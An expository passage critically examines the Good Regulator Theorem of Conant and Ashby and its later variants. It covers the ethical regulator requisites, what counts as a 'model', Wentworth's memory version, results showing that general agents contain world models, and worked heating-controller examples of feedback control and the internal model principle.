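The conference paper states and explains each of the nine requisites. The 2020 version, which the journal labels a concept paper, adds a section headed as a proof. To show that each requisite is necessary, Mick Ashby asks whether a regulator could be effective or ethical without it, and calls the answer "rather obvious". He suggests using a thumb to cover each requisite in a diagram of the regulator and considering whether the rest could work.

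Suppose an unmanned trawler fishes on every trip, whatever is in the water. If it always meets cod or herring, it brings home a good catch every time without any information about which fish is there, any choice of actions or any prediction. One could reply that its designer had the information and made the prediction, but then these requisites describe the designer as much as the regulator.

As evidence that the nine requisites are sufficient, Mick Ashby reports that none of the systems he has considered relies on anything else. He invites readers to find a missing requisite, which he would add to the list, and concedes that it is impossible to prove that no exception exists. This is a reasonable way to compile a list, but it doesn't prove sufficiency, and the claim is hard to test if he can extend the list after every counterexample. The paper also doesn't define a regulator, an outcome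 or an adequate amount of any requisite precisely enough for a proof in the sense of the 1970 paper or Harwood's post. The ethical regulator theorem is therefore a proposal supported by argument rather than a proven theorem.

The paper also expresses effectiveness as the product of six values between 0 and 1, one for each of the first six requisites. The conference paper used five, leaving out purpose. The product is meant to show that a serious weakness in one requisite ruins the whole regulator, and Mick Ashby says that calculating meaningful values is neither necessary nor possible. For an ethical regulator he replaces variety with variety minus ethics, since rules remove options, and concludes that politicians who lie and cheat have an advantage over those who don't. Expected utility gives a more careful version of this, in which removing actions never raises the best achievable score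 and lowers it only if every best action is removed.

Mick Ashby uses "ethical" to mean acceptable in a given society, as defined by its laws, regulations and customs. He accepts that a law-abiding machine might blindly obey unjust laws, such as those of Nazi Germany, and leaves that problem to politics. He also says that the theorem can't prove that a set of rules is ethical. Like the versions with a goal set or a utility function, it takes the goal as given.

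His "law of inevitable ethical inadequacy" states that a designer who doesn't ask for a secure ethical system gets "an insecure unethical system". He reasons that security and ethics cost money, so a designer who aims only at effectiveness will leave them out. That is plausible as a tendency, but "inevitable" is too strong, because a regulator can behave well by luck, just as one that minimises entropy may happen to hold a room at a comfortable temperature.

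The nine requisites are more convincing as a checklist. For each one, Mick Ashby has evaluators ask how the system could fail or be subverted, how they could improve it and whether it is adequate, which makes 27 questions. In *How to Apply the Ethical Regulator Theorem to Crises*, he uses the same headings to look for the causes of a crisis, provided that the nine requisites "are indeed necessary and sufficient". *Ethical Regulators and Super-Ethical Systems* discusses the Boeing 737 MAX, whose flight-control software relied on a single sensor to measure the aircraft's angle. When the sensor failed on a flight in October 2018, the software forced the nose down and all 189 people on board died. An evaluator who asked how the software's information could fail would have had a good chance of noticing the single sensor, whether or not the list of requisites is complete.

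## Whether a good regulator must be a model

Replacing entropy with a goal changes which regulators count as good, but it doesn't determine whether they are models. The trawler's captain who fishes on every trip has a sensible goal and always achieves it. He also does the same thing whatever is in the water, so nobody could learn which fish are there by watching him. By the 1970 definition he is still a model of the system, because a constant policy is a function of the state.

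People who cite the theorem usually mean more by "model" than its proof supports. For example, *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) cites it for the claim that a decision-maker must have a good model of its environment, and adds that the model must capture every feature necessary for control, which may include spatial, temporal and social structure. *From Maps to Metabolism* (2026) denies that the theorem supports machine consciousness, but still accepts that regulation requires an internal model.

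### Isomorphism, homomorphism and the function from S to R

An isomorphism is a one-to-one correspondence that preserves structure. A clock with Arabic numerals and a clock with Roman numerals are isomorphic. Each hour on one matches exactly one hour on the other, and the match holds as time passes. If one clock shows 3 when the other shows III, then an hour later they show 4 and IV. Anyone who can see one clock can work out what the other shows.

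A homomorphism also preserves structure, but it can merge several states into one. Suppose a lamp is lit at odd hours and dark at even ones. The lamp doesn't reveal the hour, because twelve hours share two lamp states, but it does keep step with the clock. Moving the clock forward one hour always corresponds to switching the lamp. If δ is the clock's hourly step, δ′ the lamp's, and h the function from hours to lamp states, then

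h(δ(s)) = δ′(h(s)) for every hour s.

Now suppose the lamp is lit only at the prime hours, 2, 3, 5, 7 and 11. Its state is still a function of the hour, but this function is not a homomorphism. The lamp is lit at 2 and 3 but dark at 4, so a lit lamp can be followed by either state, and no rule δ′ can give the lamp's next state from its present one.

Conant and Ashby's theorem establishes only that the regulator's action is a function h of the system's state S, so the same state always gets the same action. The function couldn't preserve the system's dynamics, because the proof treats S as a single random variable and has no time steps.

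Conant and Ashby describe the relation as a type of isomorphism and write it as

ρ(i) = h[σ(i)],

where i is an input that the system and the regulator share, σ(i) is the system's response to it and ρ(i) is the regulator's. But they don't require h to be one-to-one, and the formula compares only the two responses, not what happens inside either part. They consider the modelling "stronger" when there is a shared input, yet a regulator that ignores the input satisfies the formula too, with a constant h.

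Later descriptions often credit the theorem with more than it proves. *Verifying Good Regulator Conditions for Hypergraph Observers* (2026) states that the regulator must be a "homomorphic image" of the system. The prime-hour lamp shows that a function does not guarantee this. *The Algorithmic Regulator* comes closer to the truth by describing h as preserving the structure relevant to the task. If some policy can make the outcome certain, and no single action would give that outcome in both of two states, an optimal regulator has to act differently in them. It may ignore every other difference between the states.

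### Regulators that carry no information about the system

Mutual information measures how much someone learns about the state by seeing the action. It is the entropy of the action minus the entropy that remains once the state is known:

I(R; S) = H(R) − H(R|S).

The last term is zero for a deterministic policy, so the information equals H(R). Suppose pheasants come from the far left, left, right and far right with equal probability.

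| Hunter's policy | Information about the bird's direction |
|---|---|
| A different swing for each direction | 2 bits |
| Left for both left-hand directions, right for both right-hand ones | 1 bit |
| Always left | 0 bits |

The optimal policy depends on the gun. With a rifle, the hunter may need all four swings. If his shot spread widely enough for one swing to cover the whole sky, "always left" would never miss and would be one of the theorem's simplest optimal regulators. The theorem therefore sets no minimum on how much a good regulator's actions reveal about the system.

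A defender could reply that a constant regulator still suits its system. An engineer who leaves a lamp on in a windowless cellar has chosen well for that cellar, and would choose differently for a greenhouse. This does connect the regulator to the system, through the outcome function ψ and the probabilities P(S), but the 1970 definition concerns how actions vary with states. The connection is also too common to be interesting, since a brick that holds a door open suits the door in the same way.

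The definition is just as loose at the other extreme. *Fixing the Good Regulator Theorem* points out that the regulator of a very complex system could be the identity function, which returns whatever it receives. In the 1970 proof, the regulator receives the system's complete state, so it can copy that state without modelling anything. The copy contains all the information about the present state, but none about what the system will do next or how it would respond to an action.

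### Policies and predictions

The mathematician John Baez tried to read the 1970 paper in 2016 and got stuck. He complained that it uses basic notation in nonstandard ways and doesn't clearly state its hypotheses and conclusion, so he offered his own guess at the core of the theorem. Virgo and colleagues credit his blog post with pointing out, before Wentworth's did, that the proof covers fewer regulators than the title suggests. A reply to Baez, *Homunculomorphisms • 2* (2016), separates whether a regulator has knowledge of a system from whether that knowledge takes the form of a model. The distinction is helpful because a constant regulator's actions show no knowledge of the state in any form, which is a more basic problem than whether "model" is the right word.

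Wentworth, a harsher critic, suspects that the paper's title and summary are the most misleading he has ever seen on a mathematical work. He considers the claim "simply false" if "making a model" means reconstructing a system's variables, parameters or structure from information about them.

Harwood also thinks the 1970 paper makes misleading claims, and notes in *A Straightforward Explanation of the Good Regulator Theorem* that people disagree about whether the paper shows what its title states. His own version, *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem*, uses random variables and the conditional probabilities that link them. In those terms, the 1970 conclusion is that the value of one random variable, S, fixes the value of another, R.

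The note on reinforcement learning that raised the example of closed eyes compares this definition with how programmers use the word "model". In reinforcement learning, a model is a rule that gives the probabilities of the next state for every combination of state and action, not a policy. "Model-free" methods learn a policy without learning such a rule, yet by the 1970 definition those policies are models. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) make a similar criticism in *General agents contain world models*. On their reading, the theorem shows that an agent that minimises entropy must have a deterministic policy, which the 1970 paper then interprets as a model.

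The heating controller with the clear, windy and cloudy evenings can illustrate three meanings of "model".

| Meaning | What the controller might contain | What someone could learn from it |
|---|---|---|
| Function from states to actions (1970) | "Heat after clear evenings, not after cloudy ones" | What the controller will do |
| Estimate of the state | "After a clear evening, the chance of a cold night is 0.8" | What the night will probably be like |
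| Predictive model | "Heating on a mild night makes the house stuffy" | What each action would lead to |

The first entry doesn't determine the other two. A controller that heats after clear evenings could serve an owner who hates stuffy rooms and lives in a very cold climate, or one who doesn't mind them and lives in a milder climate. Even the last meaning has several variants. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) calls the term "world model" surprisingly ambiguous, and reports that people use it for models of dynamics, video generators, learned simulators and models that predict observations and actions together.

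### Wentworth's version with memory

Wentworth's expected-utility version of the theorem leaves a gap. The second owner's controller heats the house every evening, so its actions carry no information about the posterior. Wentworth closes the gap by requiring the regulator to store information before it knows how that information will be used.

Wentworth's regulator receives two inputs. The first, X, contains evidence about the system S. The regulator compresses X into a memory, M, and loses access to X. The second input, Y, then sets the task, which Wentworth calls choosing the game. The regulator uses M and Y to choose its action, and the outcome depends on the action, the system state and the task.

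He gives four conditions under which M has to be a model:

- The regulator maximises expected utility exactly.
- Information arrives in at least two stages, so the regulator has to store some of it.
- Storage is costly, so M contains as little information as optimal play allows.
- For any two different posteriors, there is at least one task for which the best play differs.

His formula also assumes that the task carries no evidence about the system. For a first input x, the expected utility is

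Σ_y P(y) Σᵣ P(r|x, y) Σₛ P(s|x) v(r, s, y),

where v(r, s, y) is the average utility of action r in state s when the task is y. The argument then has two halves.

1. Suppose that two first inputs, x and x′, give the same posterior. As in the version without memory, the same strategy is then optimal after either. A regulator that stores as little as possible doesn't distinguish them, and M(x) = M(x′).
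2. Suppose that x and x′ give different posteriors. By the fourth condition, some task requires different play after each. If M(x) and M(x′) were the same, the regulator would have identical information when that task arrived and couldn't play both correctly. So M(x) and M(x′) differ.

Together these give

M(x) = M(x′) exactly when P(S|x) = P(S|x′).

There is one memory content for each posterior, so the memory and the posterior are isomorphic in the one-to-one sense, which the 1970 proof did not establish. Wentworth first assumes that the optimal strategy is unique, then argues that the result holds without this assumption, because a regulator with minimal memory uses the same strategy for two inputs whenever it can.

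To turn the heating controller into an example, suppose that it sees the sky at dusk and only learns at bedtime who is sleeping in the house. As before, the first owner gives a stuffy house a utility of 4 and the second gives it 6. A guest whom stuffy air makes seriously ill gives it −50. For an occupant who gives a stuffy house the utility u, heating is better when the chance of a cold night is above

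(10 − u) / (20 − u),

which is 0.375 for the first owner, 0.286 for the second and 0.857 for the guest. The table adds frosty evenings, which have a 0.9 chance of a cold night.

| Evening | Chance of a cold night | First owner | Second owner | Guest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frosty | 0.9 | On | On | On |
| Clear | 0.8 | On | On | Off |
| Windy | 0.8 | On | On | Off |
| Cloudy | 0.3 | Off | On | Off |

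If only the second owner sleeps there, the controller can leave its memory empty and turn the heating on. If either owner might sleep there, it needs two memory contents, one for cloudy evenings and one for the rest. If the guest might come too, it also has to distinguish frosty evenings from clear and windy ones. It then has three memory contents, one for each posterior, and never needs to distinguish clear evenings from windy ones.

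A controller that stored a photograph of the sky would perform just as well, but its memory would distinguish clear evenings from windy ones and so contain more than the posterior. Of the four conditions, only the penalty on storage rules this out. The variety of tasks rules out storing less. That condition is harder to meet, because every pair of posteriors needs a task that separates them. If frosty evenings had a 0.81 chance of a cold night, none of the three occupants would give the controller a reason to distinguish them from clear ones.

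If the first input can lead to more than one posterior, a constant regulator can't be optimal for tasks that satisfy the fourth condition, so this result doesn't apply to it. The unmanned trawler that always fishes has only one task, and the theorem doesn't require it to remember anything.

Wentworth concludes that his regulator must use a model internally. His result does constrain the regulator's memory, but only in which inputs lead to different memories, not in the form of the memories or the process that makes and reads them. The controller could put a red, white or blue peg in a hole, or store a list of answers such as "on for the first owner, on for the second, off for the guest". Each list in the table corresponds to exactly one posterior, so a memory containing such a list satisfies the theorem as well as one containing the number 0.8. Someone who found the white peg could learn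 nothing about the weather from it without knowing the controller's code and the chances that go with each kind of evening.

### Beliefs that an observer attributes

Researchers in artificial life have built many agents that perform tasks with no apparent model, which seems to contradict the claim in Conant and Ashby's title. Virgo and colleagues resolve the conflict by changing what "model" means. Conant and Ashby's 1970 paper says a regulator *is* a model if its behaviour resembles a coarser version of the system's. Virgo and colleagues instead say that a regulator *has* a model if an observer can consistently treat its internal states as beliefs about its environment.

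Their agent and environment are deterministic and change in discrete steps. At each step the agent acts, the environment changes and produces a sensor reading, and the agent updates its state in response. By their lenient test, the agent is a good regulator if the good set, G, contains a non-empty set K of joint states that the pair never leaves once inside.

For each agent state x, the observer defines the attributed belief as

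B(x) = {y : (x, y) is in K},

the set of environment states that can accompany x within K. When B(x) has one member, the observer treats the agent as certain. When it contains every environment state, the agent has no idea.

After each action and sensor reading, the agent's next belief must include every state the environment could now be in, given only that it was in B(x) before, which action the agent took and what the sensor read. The belief may include other states, because Virgo and colleagues allow an agent to forget. They prove that the beliefs meet this requirement exactly when the pair can never leave K. Since K also lies inside G, the goal is satisfied in every state that the agent "believes" possible. Their theorem is that an agent is a good regulator if and only if an observer can interpret it in this way.

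A lighthouse lamp on a timer is a small example. Day and night last twelve hours each, the timer switches the lamp every twelve hours, and the goal is for the lamp to be lit at night and dark by day. Let K contain the two combinations "lit, night" and "dark, day". The lamp and the time of day alternate between these combinations forever, so the lamp is a good regulator. B(lit) is {night} and B(dark) is {day}. An observer can say that the lit lamp believes it is night, and that its belief correctly changes twelve hours later. If a keeper set the timer twelve hours late, the lamp would be lit by day and dark at night, and its attributed beliefs would always be false. It would still pass the test, because the test requires only one good starting point.

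Now suppose ships need light only at night and nobody minds a lamp that burns by day. A lamp that is always lit meets this goal. It has a single state, and B(lit) is {day, night}, a belief that never changes and excludes nothing. The theorem still applies to this constant regulator, but the model it gets is trivial. Virgo and colleagues give the example of a doorstop, which achieves its goal merely by existing, and doubt that anyone should take the beliefs attributed to it seriously. Their example at the other extreme is a detective, whose beliefs change with every clue and actually reflect what she knows.

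Much of the knowledge attributed to the timer-driven lamp comes from the observer. The observer's description of the environment includes the fact that night follows day, and the lamp contributes only a state that happens to alternate at the same rate. Virgo and colleagues accept this, and hold that the model belongs to the observer as much as to the agent, although the agent really does have the pattern that makes the interpretation possible. A different choice of K would lead to different beliefs.

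Virgo and colleagues also reject the advice to designers that Conant and Ashby drew from their theorem. If a doorstop has a model in the relevant sense, designers have no reason to begin by building one just because every good regulator has one. To be informative about a particular agent, the theorem would need a measure of how far the agent's beliefs are from trivial, which Virgo and colleagues leave for later work. They add that the extension to systems with randomness is not obvious.

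### Extracting a model from an agent with many goals

Richens and his colleagues at Google DeepMind ask what an observer could learn about an environment from an agent's choices alone. Their answer concerns predictive models, the third meaning of "model" in the heating-controller table, and leaves less to the observer's discretion.

Their environment has finitely many states and at least two actions. In state s, action a leads to state s′ with a fixed probability p, and the agent can eventually get from any state to any other. The agent sees the state and is deterministic. Its goal can be any from a large class. Each goal is a sequence of steps, such as "reach this state eventually, then that one immediately", or a choice between several such sequences. A goal's depth, n, is the number of steps in its longest sequence. An agent has failure rate δ if, for every goal up to depth n, its chance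 of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance.

Extraction works by offering the agent pairs of goals that amount to bets. Suppose a cast of the nets on a fishing ground fills the hold with probability 0.35. A researcher who doesn't know this number asks the captain to hoist a red or a blue flag and then cast twenty times. The captain succeeds if he hoists red and the hold fills at most k times, or if he hoists blue and it fills more than k times.

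When k is 6, the chance of "at most 6" is 0.42, so a captain who always picks the likelier goal hoists the blue flag. When k is 7, the chance of "at most 7" is 0.60, so he hoists the red one. The researcher sees him switch at 7 and estimates the probability as 7/20, or 0.35. The researcher can reconstruct the whole environment from the captain's choices alone by repeating this for every state, action and next state.

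Real agents sometimes choose the wrong flag, which blurs the switching point. Richens and colleagues prove that the estimate p̂ nevertheless satisfies

|p̂ − p| ≤ √[2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))].

| True probability p | Goal depth n | Failure rate δ | Largest possible error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.1 | 0.745 |
| 0.5 | 101 | 0.1 | 0.075 |
| 0.5 | 1,001 | 0.9 | 0.071 |
| 0.001 | 101 | 0.1 | 0.005 |

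For goals of depth 2 the bound is useless, because always guessing 0.5 would guarantee a smaller error. Long goals make up for a high failure rate, as the third row shows. In the last row the possible error is small but nearly five times the true probability, so a competent agent may know almost nothing about rare events.

Unlike the 1970 theorem, this result covers suboptimal agents. The proof requires the agent to be competent only at a small subset of n goals, not at every goal in the class. In an experiment, Richens and colleagues trained agents in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumption, but a simplified version of the method still recovered the environment with a low average error. The error shrank roughly in proportion to 1/√n as the agents mastered longer goals.

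Richens and colleagues prove that if an agent pursues only goals that its first action must achieve immediately, its policy gives no useful bound on any transition probability, even if the agent is optimal. Its choices may still show which of two actions makes a state more likely, but not how likely the state is. Conant and Ashby's regulator acts once and has a single measure of success, so it resembles this agent more than a general one. That is probably why their proof could yield only a policy.

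The result about general agents also places no constraint on a constant regulator. The researcher can attach an impossible goal, such as filling the hold more than twenty times in twenty casts, to whichever flag the captain always hoists. The captain then always fails, even when the other goal in the pair was certain to succeed, so his failure rate is 1 and the bound places no limit on the error. He may still be an excellent regulator of his own catch, but the theorem doesn't apply to regulators that are good at only one thing.

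Richens and colleagues present their result as an answer to the roboticist Rodney Brooks, who proposed that the world is its own best model and that intelligent behaviour doesn't need explicit representations. The result only partly answers him. It shows that the agent's policy contains enough information to reconstruct the environment, but, as they acknowledge, it doesn't show that the agent uses a model, for instance to plan. An enormous table listing the right action for each goal and situation would satisfy the theorem. A follower of Brooks can accept that such a table encodes the world and still deny that the agent represents it anywhere. But whoever compiled the table must have had that information, so the theorem does rule out a general agent that hasn't learned how its environment works.

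Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, removes two of the assumptions. His agents may choose at random, and they may see only part of the state. For goals of depth 2n + 1, the error is then at most

√[2p(1 − p)L / n] + 2L/(3n) + 1/n, where L = ln[2(1 − δ) / (1 − 2δ)].

With p = 0.5, δ = 0.1 and a depth of 201, this gives 0.079, compared with 0.053 from the original bound for deterministic agents. The failure rate now has to be below one half, because an agent could choose between the two flags by tossing a coin, which would reveal nothing, and still achieve at least half the best possible chance of success on every pair.

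Cifuentes also shows that simpler goals are enough for a deterministic agent with a failure rate below one half. The researcher can use pairs of plain sequences, such as a run of casts that all fill the hold against a run that all fail. The error then shrinks in proportion to (log n)/n, which is faster than before.

The extension to partial observation implies that an agent that is good at these goals must have learned the transition probabilities even if every state looks the same to it, which Cifuentes himself finds counterintuitive. He explains that the goals refer to the real states, whether or not the agent can see them. After choosing its flag, the agent can wander at random until it has visited the right state often enough, because the goals don't penalise delay. It needs skill only to choose the better bet, and it can win without ever finding out that it has won. Cifuentes warns that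 a penalty for slowness might make the result false. If the goals referred only to what the agent observes, an agent in a world where everything looks alike could be optimal without knowing anything about the states behind its observations.

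## Whether the theorem covers thermostats and other feedback controllers

An ordinary room thermostat measures the temperature of the room and turns the heating on when the reading falls too far below the set point. It has no outdoor sensor. In the terms of the 1970 theorem, it responds to the outcome, Z, whereas the regulator in Conant and Ashby's proof responds only to the system state, S.

Richard Kennaway raised this objection in the comments on Harwood's tutorial, whose standard example is a thermostat that measures the weather. Kennaway pointed out that no causal arrow runs from the weather to a real thermostat, so the theorem doesn't apply to one. He said the same of every device that senses the variable it controls, which in his view means every control system.

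Other commenters offered exceptions, such as a dishwasher that runs through its programme without checking the plates, and a robot that works out its position by counting the turns of its wheels. Kennaway replied that such a robot controls only its estimate of its position, which can drift from its true position. He considers control without feedback almost a contradiction in terms, and thinks one might as well call the screws in a piece of furniture a controller. His view seems too strict, because Conant and Ashby's hunter fires without feedback on where the shot will go. But feedback is so common in engineering that a theorem about regulation would be much less interesting if it didn't cover it.

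### Error control, cause control and the cow

Conant and Ashby anticipated the objection. They call feedback "error-controlled" regulation and contrast it with "cause-controlled" regulation, in which the regulator senses the disturbance directly. In their view, an error-controlled regulator still receives information about the disturbance, but only after that information has passed through the system. For example, a thermostat reacts to cold weather only once the room has cooled.

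Conant and Ashby give the example of a cow. When its blood temperature falls, a centre in its brain makes the muscles and liver produce more heat, but this reflex acts only after the blood has cooled. If an experimenter puts a sensitive temperature recorder in the cow's brain and drives ice-cold air past the animal, the recorded temperature rises without falling first, because the nervous system senses the cold at the skin and acts before the blood can cool. Conant and Ashby conclude that the error-controlled reflex is only a reserve, and that feedback in general is "a primitive and demonstrably inferior method".

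Conant and Ashby call error-controlled regulation inferior because it can't reduce the entropy of the outcome to zero. Ashby had discussed this kind of regulator in *An Introduction to Cybernetics*. *Ashby Ch 12*, an online summary of the book's twelfth chapter, explains that the regulator gets information about disturbances only through their effect on the outcome, so the better it holds the outcome constant, the less information it can get.

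Conant had used information theory to study the two types of regulator in *The Information Transfer Required in Regulatory Processes* (1969). He describes error-controlled regulators as essentially coding devices that exploit constraints in the sequence of disturbances. Cause-controlled regulators escape some of their limitations but need enough channel capacity (the rate at which they can take in and pass on information). According to the 1970 paper, he also showed that error control conserves the information flowing from the disturbances to the outcome, whereas cause control can destroy it.

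Conant and Ashby call feedback inferior and restrict the rest of their paper to cause control, though they say that much of it will also be true of error control. After the proof, they go further and claim that the theorem "applies equally well" to both, because the regulator's inputs do not appear in the proof. Both claims can be tested on a simple heating system.

### A heated room

Let T be the temperature of a room, T_out the temperature outside and u the heating, with time in hours. Suppose that

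dT/dt = −(T − T_out) + u.

The first term is the heat the room loses to the outside. A proportional controller heats in proportion to the error, which is the distance below the set point. With a set point of 20 °C, let

u = 9(20 − T).

The room settles when the heating balances the loss, which happens at

T = 18 + T_out/10.

It therefore settles at 18 °C when it is 0 °C outside and at 19 °C when it is 10 °C. It can't settle at 20 °C in either case, because the heating would then be zero and the room would cool. Replacing the 9 with 99 brings the two settled temperatures to 19.8 °C and 19.9 °C. If the two outdoor temperatures are equally likely and Z records the exact settled temperature, the outcome entropy is 1 bit with either controller, because the settled temperatures still differ.

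This controller conserves information in Conant's sense. Anyone who reads the indoor thermometer after the room temperature has settled can calculate the outdoor temperature from T_out = 10T − 180.

Engineers usually remove the remaining error by adding an integral term, I, which accumulates the error over time:

u = 9(20 − T) + I, with dI/dt = 9(20 − T).

The integral term grows while the room is too cold, shrinks while the room is too warm, and stops changing only when the room is at 20 °C. The term settles at I = 20 − T_out, which is 20 when the outside temperature is 0 °C and 10 when it is 10 °C. The room settles at 20 °C in both cases, so the entropy of the settled temperature is zero.

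That seems to contradict Conant and Ashby, but the room takes time to settle. Suppose it is at 20 °C when the weather suddenly changes from 10 °C to 0 °C. The error t hours later is

20 − T = 1.25(e^−t − e^−9t).

The room cools to about 19.2 °C in the first 16 minutes, and takes about two and a half hours to return to within 0.1 °C of 20 °C. Like the cow's blood, the room has to cool before the controller can react.

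Anyone who knows the controller and the starting value of I can still work out the weather from a complete record of the room's temperature. They can calculate u from the record, and the room equation then gives T_out = dT/dt + T − u. So Conant and Ashby's claim about entropy is right if Z is the whole course of the temperature and the weather can change unpredictably, but wrong if Z is only the temperature at which the room settles.

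Their claim that feedback is inferior needs a stronger qualification. A cause-controlled heater that senses only the weather can use the rule u = 20 − T_out, which holds the room at 20 °C without any dip if the room obeys the equation exactly. The last two columns of the table show what happens if someone leaves a window ajar and the room loses heat 20% faster.

| Controller | 0 °C outside | 10 °C outside | 0 °C outside, window ajar | 10 °C outside, window ajar |
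|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weather only | 20 °C | 20 °C | 16.7 °C | 18.3 °C |
| Proportional | 18 °C | 19 °C | 17.6 °C | 18.8 °C |
| Proportional and integral | 20 °C | 20 °C | 20 °C | 20 °C |

The weather-only heater is best in a room its designer understands perfectly, but a window the designer didn't account for is enough to make it work badly. When a commenter proposed a house controlled this way, Kennaway answered that the model would have to include the walls, the heater's power, any people and pets, the temperature next door and anything else the designer hadn't thought of, "all to avoid the cost of a thermometer".

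Even the cow example supports a more favourable view of feedback. If the skin sensors regulated perfectly, the cow's temperature would neither fall nor rise in the cold air. The rise is an error too, and the temperature centre in the brain can respond to it. An animal with both kinds of control seems better off than one with either alone.

### Why the proof doesn't carry over

Whether the theorem "applies equally well" to feedback depends on what S stands for. If S is the weather, the proof requires a regulator that can set its action separately for each kind of weather. The thermostat can't do this at the moment the weather changes, because its reading is still 20 °C. A regulator that could measure the weather would do better, so the thermostat isn't optimal and the theorem doesn't apply to it.

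If S is the temperature of the room, the thermostat does measure S, but the heating it turns on affects the temperature it measures next. The probabilities P(S) then depend on the policy. Conant and Ashby's proof compares policies while holding P(S) fixed, so the comparison is not valid here.

The theorem's conclusion can also fail for a good feedback controller. Just after the weather turns from 10 °C to 0 °C, the room is still at 20 °C and the integral controller heats at a rate of 10. Once the room has settled, it is again at 20 °C and the weather is still at 0 °C, but the heating rate is 20, so the controller's action is not a function of the room temperature and the weather. An analyst can restore the function by adding the controller's integral I to the state, but I is part of the regulator, so the regulator would then be partly a model of itself.

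The conclusion is trivially true of a simpler thermostat that has no memory. In the comments on *Fixing the Good Regulator Theorem*, Wentworth remarks that the theorem's content is trivial for feedback control, and that Conant and Ashby don't mention this. He doesn't explain why, but one likely reason is that such a controller acts on its reading by a fixed rule. If S is the room temperature, the action is a function of S whether or not the controller works well. A thermostat with its wires crossed, which heats a room that is already too warm, also satisfies the conclusion.

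### Unrolling the loop

Harwood defended his use of the thermostat by dividing time into steps. His diagram is a causal Bayes net, a network of arrows showing which variables affect which, and such a network can't contain a loop. A thermostat and a room form a loop, but the steps turn this loop into a chain. The temperature at one step affects the thermostat's next action, which affects the next temperature, and so on.

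Kennaway rejected this. He argued that time is continuous outside digital electronics, so a thermostat has no time step, and the causal relationships an analyst sees may depend on the step she chooses. He also objected that the chain has indefinitely many variables. An analyst can handle them only by using the fact that the pattern repeats, and Kennaway considered this to be studying a loop without acknowledging it.

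Commenters on the other side replied that the analyst can make the steps as short as she likes. One of them cited the sampling theorem, according to which sampling a signal at more than twice its highest frequency loses no information. The same commenter thought that mutual influence over time differed from variables causing one another at the same instant, and that ordinary induction could handle an endless chain.

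The heated room gives both sides some support. Suppose the proportional controller reads the thermometer every h hours and keeps the heating constant in between, and that it can cool as well as heat. Each interval then multiplies the room's distance from its settled temperature by

10e^−h − 9.

With a reading every 6 minutes (h = 0.1), the factor is about 0.05 and the room settles almost at once. If the readings are 15 minutes apart (h = 0.25), the factor is about −1.2, and the room alternates between too warm and too cold by a larger amount each time. The choice of step matters, as Kennaway said, but a short enough step closely reproduces the continuous controller.

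Unrolling is therefore a legitimate way to describe feedback, but the 1970 theorem still doesn't cover the thermostat. As another commenter noted, the unrolled chain has no arrow from the weather to the thermostat. Each action depends on the previous outcome, whose probabilities depend on the policy. Harwood's generalised theorem could cover a single link of the chain, with the thermometer reading as the observation X, but the best action for one link may be a poor one for later links.

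The two sides also disagreed about how much it matters that real controllers work without the theorem. Kennaway gave the example of a commercial device for precise temperature control that senses only the temperature and whose manual mentions no model. It uses a PID controller, which adds terms for the present error, its accumulated total (the integral) and its rate of change. His opponent replied that the theorem concerns optimal control, which PID controllers don't provide in general. That is true, but it means that the theorem doesn't cover many controllers that people rely on.

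### The set point

Conant and Ashby's measure also works poorly for the set point, the number a thermostat's owner cares about most. The table shows the effect of raising the heated room's set point from 20 °C to 40 °C.

| Controller | Set point | 0 °C outside | 10 °C outside | Entropy of the settled temperature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional | 20 °C | 18 °C | 19 °C | 1 bit |
| Proportional and integral | 20 °C | 20 °C | 20 °C | 0 bits |
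| Proportional | 40 °C | 36 °C | 37 °C | 1 bit |
| Proportional and integral | 40 °C | 40 °C | 40 °C | 0 bits |

The integral controller holds the room as steady at 40 °C as at 20 °C. By the 1970 measure, it is also a better regulator at 40 °C than the proportional controller that keeps the room between 18 °C and 19 °C.

The controller's equations explain why. Write r for the set point and e = r − T for the error. For the controller with the integral term, the two equations combine into

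d²e/dt² + 10 de/dt + 9e = −dT_out/dt.

The set point r has cancelled out, so the size of the error and the time it takes to disappear depend on the weather and the controller, not on the set point. The set point is needed only to convert the error e back into a temperature, T = r − e. The 1970 theorem has no variable corresponding to r.

Treating the dial as part of the system state makes the problem worse, because the theorem's criterion of minimum outcome entropy then favors a thermostat that doesn't respond to the dial. Suppose the owner sets 21 °C for half the time and 17 °C for the other half. A thermostat that always matches the dial has an outcome entropy of 1 bit, while one that holds 17 °C, or even 40 °C, regardless of the dial has an entropy of zero.

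### The internal model principle

When Kennaway complained that the theorem leaves out time, Harwood suggested that he look at the internal model principle, a result from control theory that does apply to feedback. Harwood's tutorial *The Internal Model Principle* quotes a common summary of the principle, that a feedback regulator must incorporate a dynamic model of its environment, and says that every word of that summary needs a footnote.

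Bruce Francis and W. Murray Wonham gave the principle its name and classic form in 1976. Laakkonen (2022), in *A fractional representation approach to the robust regulation problem*, also credits Davison with the result. In the classic version, the plant (the thing under control, such as the room) obeys linear equations that don't change over time. Disturbances push the plant off course, and a reference signal sets the target for its output. Both kinds of signal follow known equations, although their starting values may be unknown. The controller has to keep the whole loop stable and reduce the error to zero, even after small changes in certain parameters of the plant.

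Francis and Wonham proved that such a controller must use feedback from the regulated variable, and that the feedback path must contain a model of the dynamics of the disturbance and reference signals. It needn't contain a model of the plant.

The integral term is the simplest such model. Suppose the room is at exactly 20 °C. The error is zero, so the thermometer gives the controller nothing to act on. Yet the controller has to keep heating at a rate of 20 if it is 0 °C outside and at a rate of 10 if it is 10 °C. Some part of it must be able to hold either number without any help from its input. The integral term can, because at zero error it obeys

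dI/dt = 0,

and constant weather obeys the same equation, dT_out/dt = 0. In this sense the integrator is a model of a constant disturbance. The set point is constant too, so the same integrator serves for the reference signal.

The requirement about small changes is essential. If it were always 0 °C outside, an engineer could replace the integrator with a fixed 20 added to the proportional controller's heating. The room would settle at exactly 20 °C with the window closed, but at 19.6 °C with it ajar. The integral controller returns the room to 20 °C in both cases.

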